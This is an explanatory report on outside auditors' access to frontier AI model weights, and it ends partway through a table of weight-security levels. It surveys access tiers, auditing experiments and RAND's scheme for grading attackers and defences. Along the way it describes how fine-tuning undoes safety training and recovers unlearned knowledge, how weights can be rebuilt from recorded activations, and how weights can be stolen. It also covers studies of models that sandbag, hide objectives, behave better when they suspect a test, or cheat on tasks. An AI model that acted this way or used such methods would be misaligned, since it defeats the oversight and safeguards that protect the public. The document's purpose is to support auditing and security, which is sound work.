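# Access to model weights for outside safety reviewers, and the security of those weights

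## What are model weights, and what does it mean to give a reviewer access to them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let outside reviewers test their AI models and check the companies' safety claims. Reviewers can do much of this work by typing text in and reading the model's replies. For other work, they have to see or change the computation that produces those replies. That computation uses a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who obtains the weights in effect has the model. Reviewers therefore ask for deeper access while developers worry about theft, and much of the argument is about what "access" means.

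### Weights, checkpoints and activations

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The developer sets them during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to improve the predictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research institute RAND, defines weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". The report also grades the protection of weights on a scale of five security levels.

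Developers store the weights as ordinary files, and the size is a matter of multiplication. Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is one such number), stored at one byte each:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per weight, which is also common, the file is two terabytes. A file of either size fits on a pocket-sized drive. To run the model, a holder also needs to know its architecture, meaning how its layers connect, and needs enough chips, but running a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it.

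A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training or release. Developers save many checkpoints, and it matters which one a reviewer gets. Tests before release typically use a development checkpoint (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*), and the developer may keep changing the model while the reviewer works.

Activations are the values that the model computes on the way from input to output. They change with each text, while the weights stay the same. In its policy paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks for access to activations because they can carry information that never appears in the model's written output.

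### Why it matters who holds the file

Someone who uses a model through the developer's service sends text to the developer's machines, where the developer can log, filter or refuse it, or close the user's account. None of this works on a person who has the weights and can run the model themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of open models with their safeguards stripped out, sorts safeguards by how much control over the machine they require, and both access rules and filters on inputs and outputs stop working once users run the model themselves. Only the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests remains, and the holder can change that too, because it is stored in the weights.

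Someone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its safety training. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, collects the earlier experiments. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 of computing, and another needed roughly a hundred training examples. Those models are old, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still holds that enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that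 fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques too. It mentions one more promising approach, leaving harmful topics out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach.

A model's safeguards can be removed by someone who doesn't have its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also lists an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold. The altered model stayed on the developer's machines, so the developer could in principle look at the requests and delete the result. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model from a central point, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such a model as impossible to retract. A contract can oblige a reviewer to delete a copy, and an honest reviewer will do so. But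 the weights take only minutes or hours to duplicate, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist.

All of this literature concerns public release. A single copy held by one vetted reviewer is far less exposed than a file on a public website, but the same technical facts apply to it, and they would still apply if someone stole it from the reviewer.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

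The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients (explained below) and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues put documents, source code, training data and the developer's internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses nearly the same scheme and makes explicit that white-box access includes everything in grey-box and black-box access.

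Definitions of grey-box and white-box access vary. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box if reviewers only supply their own data, and as white-box if they also choose the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, has a stricter definition of white-box access, requiring possession of the weights and checkpoints along with the training data and configuration. Its standard example of a white-box investigator is the developer. Its grey-box investigator has server logs and the standing instructions given to the model, but no access to the model's internals.

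So saying that a reviewer "had white-box access" conveys little without a list of what the reviewer could do. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use numbered levels instead of labels. Level 0 is the output alone, level 1 adds the logits, level 2 adds the activations of the last layer, and so on back to the first layer. The scale is clear, but it measures only how much a reviewer can read and doesn't cover the ability to alter the model.

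### The taxonomy of January 2026

Charnock and colleagues wanted a common language for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. They separate three aspects of access that people often conflate: what reviewers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They use these to define three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
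|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the model's raw written reasoning, safety filters on or off | Topics included in and left out of training, standing instructions, list of safety measures, performance of the filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the reviewer's data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | AL1 plus run-time settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
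| AL3 | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the reviewer's own loss function, full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to match three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. They equate AL1 with the Code's "best practice", AL2 with "the state of the art" and AL3 with "more innovative" methods. They concede that the Code allows other readings.

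Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, so on time alone their access fell well short of even AL1, the lowest level. At the other end of the scale, Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They also doubt that a developer can make up for too little access in one respect by giving more in another. Some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour), are very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a reviewer who has the complete training data.

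The AL3 row lists activations, gradients, logits and custom fine-tuning, but not reading or copying the weights. Four months later, Hurel and colleagues restated the same three levels for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and included full access to the weights in AL3. A developer that agreed to "AL3" could be agreeing to either version, and the difference between them is large.

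### Working on the internals without holding a copy

Casper and colleagues had already named the case in between "de facto white-box access", in which the reviewer can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their table of techniques, it permits the same kinds of attack, interpretability study and fine-tuning as full white-box access, and the only difference is that the parameters cannot be copied.

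It helps to take the operations one at a time.

1. Reading activations. The reviewer runs a text through the model and records the intermediate values. A small classifier trained on such records, usually called a probe, can then estimate whether the model is, say, representing a statement as false.
2. Altering activations. The reviewer changes the intermediate values during the run and watches what happens to the output. Anthropic did this to two of its own models, as Apollo Research recounts, by damping the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.
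3. Computing gradients. A gradient lists, for each number in some set, how much a chosen score would move if that number changed slightly. Reviewers use it to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, because it points towards the changes that help most. The gradient for one input is small. The gradient for all the weights is as long as the weights themselves.
4. Fine-tuning. The reviewer trains the model further, for instance to see whether a dangerous ability comes back after safety training had suppressed it. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 as a remote service, so customers changed a model whose weights they never received.
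5. Reading the weights. A reviewer's program inspects the numbers themselves. It can do so on the developer's machine and report only a summary.
6. Copying the weights. The file moves to a machine that the developer does not control.

Only copying takes the model out of the developer's control. A reviewer can do everything else on the list while the file stays where it is, provided that somebody has built the tools and checks the output.

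That proviso matters because someone with enough information about a model can reconstruct it. Casper and colleagues observe that forbidding reviewers to receive weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the model safe, because a small sample of weights reveals little, while certain products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the rest. In an idealised case, one step of a layer is y = Wx, where x is the list of activations going in, y is the list coming out and W is the table of weights. If the layer is 10,000 numbers wide, a reviewer who records 10,000 independent examples of x with their matching y can arrange them as tables X and Y and calculate W = YX⁻¹. Real models contain other steps and rounding that complicate this.

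W has 100 million entries, and the recorded y values also come to 100 million numbers. Rebuilding weights this way therefore means carrying out about as much data as copying them, so a cap on outgoing data constrains both. Learning smaller secrets takes much less data. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that log-probabilities alone can reveal the width of a model's layers.

### Three arrangements

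Developers can give a reviewer this kind of access in three ways. One is on-site access, where reviewers visit the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants, and use the developer's equipment. They can work flexibly with the model and its documentation, but they do not take a copy of the weights with them.

With hosted access, the model stays on machines the developer controls. Reviewers work remotely, sending in requests or whole experiments and getting results back. The idea goes back at least to *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), which examined "structured access" as a way to give researchers the minimum access they need for their work while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

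With a released copy, the developer gives the reviewer the weights to run on machines the reviewer chooses. The reviewer can then carry out all six operations without asking anyone, but the copy is only as secure as the place where the reviewer keeps it.

### Who the reviewers are

Non-profit evaluators do much of the best-known work. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio reviews biological risks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic in October 2026 without access to the model architecture. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with most of its most informative evidence redacted. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines white-box access as including the architecture, so even this "employee-level"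 access is not white-box by that definition.

Some governments test models through their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Commercial firms also test models. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, to run evaluations and adversarial tests.

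Academics have historically done most of their work on models whose weights are public, which they can download and examine without anyone's permission. Goyal and colleagues, for example, studied lie detection using four such models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. A method that works on open models therefore has a fair chance of working on closed ones. But academics can't settle whether a particular closed model contains a backdoor by studying a different model's weights, because the answer depends on the closed model's own weights.

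## What can reviewers find with access to a model's internals that they cannot find without it?

In early 2024, outside reviewers of closed models worked almost entirely by sending in text and reading the replies. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. Google had argued the opposite to the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

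A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so reviewers who can only query it have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss backdoors and other failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, so when a harmful request fails, they may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues expected access to gradients, activations and fine-tuning to address many of these problems.

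Researchers have since tested parts of this by hiding something in a model and checking which methods find it. The argument for fine-tuning has held up very well. The argument for reading activations looks weaker than it did in 2024, and in one large comparison an automated reviewer did better with cleverer prompts than by reading activations.

### Bringing back suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which use training to try to remove knowledge of one subject and leave the rest, and produced 65 models. They then attacked the models in 11 ways. Five attacks only searched for prompts that would elicit the knowledge. The other six tampered with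 the model itself: two altered its internal values as it ran (often called a latent-space attack), one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

To measure how well a method had worked, they calculated:

unlearning score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

The best method cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 0.70 to 0.26, where guessing gives 0.25. General ability fell by about 0.01. So its score was:

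(0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.96

The best of the five prompt attacks raised accuracy to just 0.28 (a perfect score is 1), so a reviewer who could only write prompts would have agreed that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised accuracy to 0.66, almost back to its original level.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that its staff kept secret from their co-authors, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning attacks used only 16 training steps and 128 examples at most, and for six of the eight unlearning methods a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. One method mostly resisted fine-tuning, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

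A single fine-tuning step on 64 examples seems far too little to teach the models biology, so it probably revealed what they already knew. The result does overstate what people could extract from a closed model through a website, because they can't fine-tune it. Che and colleagues treat the excess as a safety margin, like testing a building under more weight than it will ever carry. The result also gives a fair picture of what a thief could do with stolen weights. Tampering attacks improve predictions of ordinary misuse only modestly. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict how well the worst prompt attack would do, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. All of the models came from the same small Llama model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

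### Looking for a model that underperforms on purpose

A model is harder to review when it conceals something. One worry is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could and so looks less dangerous than it is.

Researchers study concealment with "auditing games", in which one group plants something in a model and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and then trained it to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. This result doesn't show that access to the internals made the difference. With only four teams, skill or luck could explain one failure. Training data is a bigger problem, because a team that has it can find a planted objective by reading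 the data, without examining any weights or activations. The game would isolate the value of access to the internals only if the losing team had the same data as the winners.

The AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of the models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden password, so that it could prove afterwards that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of the honest models odd habits, such as using many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

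The blue team had the weights throughout. For the first 160 person-hours it could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the activations, but it could not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours with fine-tuning. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
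|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five correctly without fine-tuning and two with it. At the halfway point it wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence percentages because it needed 90% certainty about a sandbagger to win, but most of its verdicts were still wrong.

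The team had seen good evidence against Cedar in the first phase. The deception probes gave it high scores on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team understandably didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, since double negatives set the probes off in Baobab, and on Oak the probes failed the team's own checks.

Fine-tuning gave clearer answers. For each task, the team trained a model on one correct answer written by a stronger model and checked whether its accuracy rose sharply, as Cedar's did. The team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking tasks, and so it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak improved by 35 percentage points.

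But honest models sometimes improve too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to believe it was sandbagging. Even Oak's 35-point gain overstates how much it was hiding, since the password restores only 13 points. One example was enough to remove the sandbagging in every case the researchers tried. Removing it is usually enough for a reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but a reviewer who wants to accuse the developer or the model of concealment needs more evidence.

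Some features of the game favored the white-box methods. Models that sandbag because of a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The red team also wasn't allowed to train its models to fool the probes, which a dishonest developer could do. Black-box methods had done reasonably well in a practice round against cruder sandbaggers, catching one of the two with no false alarms, but they failed once the red team trained its models to copy a real weaker model's answers.

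### Where better prompts beat the internals

A test with ten models and one blue team is too small to produce reliable statistics. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger one, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

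Using ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with three black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for it:

- continuing raw text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- making the target write the user's side of the conversation (53.2%)
- forcing the first words of the target's reply (51.6%)

The white-box tools read or altered activations. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On versions with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

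The agent did sometimes find things with white-box tools that it missed with chat. One version was biased against AI regulation, and the agent spotted this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into nameable parts, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

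The agent running the investigation was part of the problem. One version of the model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. The sparse autoencoder turned up a good clue, features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

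AuditBench doesn't show that white-box access is unnecessary, because none of its tools fine-tuned the target, and fine-tuning worked best in the other two experiments. Its most successful black-box tools also require the developer to let reviewers drop the chat format or write part of the reply. A developer can allow this without exposing any internals, so reviewers should probably ask for it first. But no kind of access in the study worked well on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the tougher training against confessing. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

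### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, directly threatens black-box testing. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a reviewer can learn little from good results about how it will behave in use. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark have all written in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

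Apollo Research's May 2026 argument for white-box access centres on models' suspicion that they are being tested. Its best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the suspicion itself affects behaviour. The experiment requires the ability to edit the model's reasoning and have the model continue from the edited text. Ordinary users can't do this, but it doesn't require access to weights or activations.

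Editing the reasoning only works when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the activations of another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs of this suspicion, unspoken, 6.5% of the time, while the model stated it 0.8% of the time. With a newer tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases where the model had said nothing. These figures assume the tools are accurate, and nobody has an independent way to count unspoken suspicions.

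Steering is a way to test whether the unspoken kind matters. A typical version goes like this:

1. Write pairs of prompts that are alike, except that one looks like a test and the other looks like real use.
2. Run them all and record the activations at one layer of the model.
3. Subtract the average for the real-use prompts from the average for the test prompts. The result, v, is a direction that stands roughly for "this is a test".
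4. Run the model on a safety test, and at that layer replace each activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Compare its behaviour with and without the change.

Anthropic suppressed directions of this kind in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw what Apollo Research calls "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior". Apollo Research gives no figure for the increase, so the result shows that the method can reveal some misaligned behavior, but not how much black-box tests had missed.

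The direction v may also represent more than the researcher intended. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have. The agent followed up these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with plain chat. Similarly, a model might behave worse after steering because the steering damaged it, not because it stopped suspecting a test. A reviewer can check for this by steering with the same strength in random directions and seeing whether behaviour gets just as bad.

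Apollo Research wants developers that steer their own models to give outside evaluators an equivalent service. If the service only lets reviewers switch the developer's own steering vector on and off, they can observe the effect but can't rule out that it comes from damage to the model. To check for that, they need to be able to supply their own vectors, and preferably to read activations as well.

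Apollo Research, which would itself use this access, also says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always matters. The measured rates don't support "always", but the assumption is a sensible precaution for a reviewer who can't see the activations and so can't tell which runs were affected.

### Reviewing safety research done by AI

Developers now publish safety research carried out by AI systems, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks. Checking the study's various claims requires quite different kinds of access.

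The agents worked on small open-weight models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. On each test the score was:

share of the gap closed = (new result − old result) ÷ (1 − old result)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on just one of them. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success).

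Reviewers can do most of this without access to Anthropic. For deception, a reviewer can download the same model, Gemma-2-2B, and use the published code and benchmarks to test whether the training has the claimed effect on it and on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Because the weights are public, the reviewer can also go beyond the study and look for signs that the trained model has learned to recognise deception tests rather than become more honest.

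Checking the separate claim that the agents find such methods *reliably* requires rerunning the search, which takes ordinary paid access to Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours, at roughly $4 an hour each, so a rerun would cost at most about $960 for each kind, plus the cost of the chips.

Some of the claims are about what happened during the study, and access to a model can't settle them. Chen and colleagues report that a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), which they excluded. The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it was watching. A reviewer needs the transcripts to check its work. If the reviewer reads a random 300 of the 1,562 remaining runs and finds no cheating, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate among the 1,562 below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. The monitor could still have missed up to about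 15 cases.

Reviewers also need records to assess the comparison between the agents and human researchers. For deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from experienced researchers closed 20%. But this compares the best of more than 150 attempts with the average of a few human proposals that nobody could revise. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. With the proposals, the code written for them and their individual scores, a reviewer could make a fairer comparison without access to a model.

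Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, devise training for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of the usual alignment training. The boldest claim is that this training closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Reviewers cannot check this claim by using an open-weight model instead. To recalculate the 65%, they need to query the early checkpoint, which gives the "old result" in the formula, and the version trained with Sonnet 5's method, neither of which is public. Queries are enough if reviewers can confirm that these are the checkpoints from the study. Repeating the training would require fine-tuning access to the early checkpoint. Finding out whether the training reduced misbehaviour or made the model better at spotting tests would also require access to activations.

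Anthropic adds that the winning method, which used just over 2,000 training examples, was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. If that ratio counts examples, the normal procedure uses about 30 million, a figure only Anthropic's training records could confirm. So outsiders can check the results for small public models in some depth, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the results for the kind of model it sells.

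### How much access each task needs

None of the work described so far requires reviewers to hold a copy of the weights, although the blue team in the sandbagging game had one.

The evidence also helps in judging a proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* to grade whole audits. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe access to a model.

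- AAL-1 is a review of one system over a few weeks or months. Auditors query several checkpoints, see the model's reasoning and logits, and can switch the safety filters off, but they take much of what the company tells them on trust. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000, and companies can do this now.
- AAL-2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors get grey-box access, internal documents and interviews with staff. They repeat some of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging.
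- AAL-3 lasts for years, with white-box access to all the company's models, its training data and detailed accounts of its computing. Auditors should be able to detect most deliberate concealment. In January 2026 the proposal's authors thought it might be feasible by early 2027.
- AAL-4 assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat. It adds surprise inspections and physical tests of the hardware, and late 2027 was the earliest date that the authors suggested.

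The models from which Che and colleagues later recovered hazardous biology knowledge would probably have passed an AAL-1 audit, because AAL-1 includes prompting but not fine-tuning. According to the proposal, AAL-1 can't detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to elicit. The proposal doesn't assign fine-tuning to a level. It belongs in AAL-2 if it counts as grey-box access and in AAL-3 if it counts as white-box. On the evidence so far, waiting until AAL-3 to include fine-tuning would be a mistake.

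White-box access alone doesn't bring an audit up to AAL-3 either, because a reviewer who can read every activation in the model provided learns nothing about a model the company has hidden. Finding a hidden model requires records of how the company used its chips.

| Review task | Least access needed | Lowest assurance level that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a safety method published for an open-weight model | The public weights, code and benchmarks | None needed |
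| Find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests | Queries | AAL-1 |
| Recalculate a score for an unreleased model | Queries to the exact checkpoint | AAL-1 |
| Count how often a model says that it is being tested | Its raw written reasoning | AAL-1 |
| Search for hidden behaviours with unusual prompts | Queries outside the chat format, control over the start of the reply | AAL-1, if the developer allows such queries |
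| Test whether stated suspicion of a test changes behaviour | Ability to edit the reasoning and continue from it | AAL-2 |
| Check how a study was run, including cheating and human comparisons | Transcripts, code and scores | AAL-2 |
| Recover suppressed knowledge or remove sandbagging | Fine-tuning on the reviewer's own examples | AAL-2 or AAL-3 |
| Detect unspoken suspicion of a test | Reading activations | AAL-2 or AAL-3 |
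| Test whether unspoken suspicion changes behaviour | Altering activations in directions the reviewer chooses | AAL-3 |
| Rule out large undisclosed training runs | Verified records of computing use | AAL-3 |
| Rule out deliberate deception by the company | Inspection of hardware, staff and all systems | AAL-4 |

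## How could weights be stolen, and what do the security levels promise?

A reviewer who fine-tunes a model or reads its activations needs a route to the weights, and a thief might be able to use the same route. The usual terms for how well developers guard these routes come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. The report lists ways to steal weights and defines two matching scales, one that ranks attacks by capability and one that ranks systems by the most capable attack they can withstand.

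These scales cannot be tested against known weight thefts, because there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports about models from Mistral and Meta. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew about never became public. So the scales rest on expert judgement and on break-ins at other kinds of organisation.

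### Nine kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 methods of attack, which security specialists call vectors, in nine categories:

- Running unauthorised code (4 methods): exploiting a software flaw to take command of a machine.
- Compromising credentials (4): getting hold of a genuine login, for instance by tricking an employee.
- Undermining access control (4): defeating the system that checks who may enter, for instance through a weakness in its encryption.
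- Bypassing security altogether (3): finding a badly configured system, or a second copy of the data with weaker protection.
- AI-specific attacks (5): targeting the software that trains and runs models, or sending a model many queries in order to reconstruct or imitate it.
- Unusual access to data or networks (3): tapping a line, reaching machines that have no outside connection, or picking up signals that hardware gives off as it works.
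- Physical access (7): anything from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
- Supply chain (3): going through a supplier's equipment, code or knowledge.
- Human intelligence (5): bribing, blackmailing or planting an insider, or obtaining access that the organisation itself approves.

Several of these methods of theft could involve an outside reviewer, who may hold a second copy of the weights or have access that the developer approved.

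Attackers have already used the vast majority of the methods against real organisations. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

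The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and espionage, which academics study less and fewer attackers attempt. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. They also generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that developers should work hard to reduce it.

### Five grades of attacker

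RAND's scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, grades individual operations rather than organisations. An intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against one it wants more. Later works repeat the staffing, time and budget given in RAND's definitions: *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) for OC1 and OC3, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) for OC2, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) for OC5.

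| Category | Typical attackers | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups when the target is a low priority | One person with broad security skills, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
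| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Between OC3 and OC5; the top nations can run more than 100 a year |
| OC5 | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Pricing an attack from scratch overstates its difficulty for a state that has already paid for its hacking tools and can reuse them at little extra cost. Even an OC3 budget is small compared with the value of the target. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, about 78 times the maximum OC3 budget.

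RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled employee belongs there even without a team or budget, because the definition of OC2 explicitly excludes attackers who already have access. A dishonest reviewer with inside access is in much the same position as a dishonest employee, so SL3 is the lowest level on this scale meant to provide any protection against such a reviewer.

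### Five levels of defence

Each security level corresponds to the attacker with the same number. RAND gives each level a definition, which states the results the level should achieve, and a benchmark, which lists the measures that experts consider the minimum for achieving them. Each benchmark includes all the measures in the benchmarks below it.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Main additions |
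|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwarts amateurs | Software updates, multifactor authentication, access controls and logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Likely thwarts most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, visitor logs, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Likely thwarts crime syndicates or insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
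| SL4 | Likely thwarts most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, a ban on devices near the weights, four independent layers |
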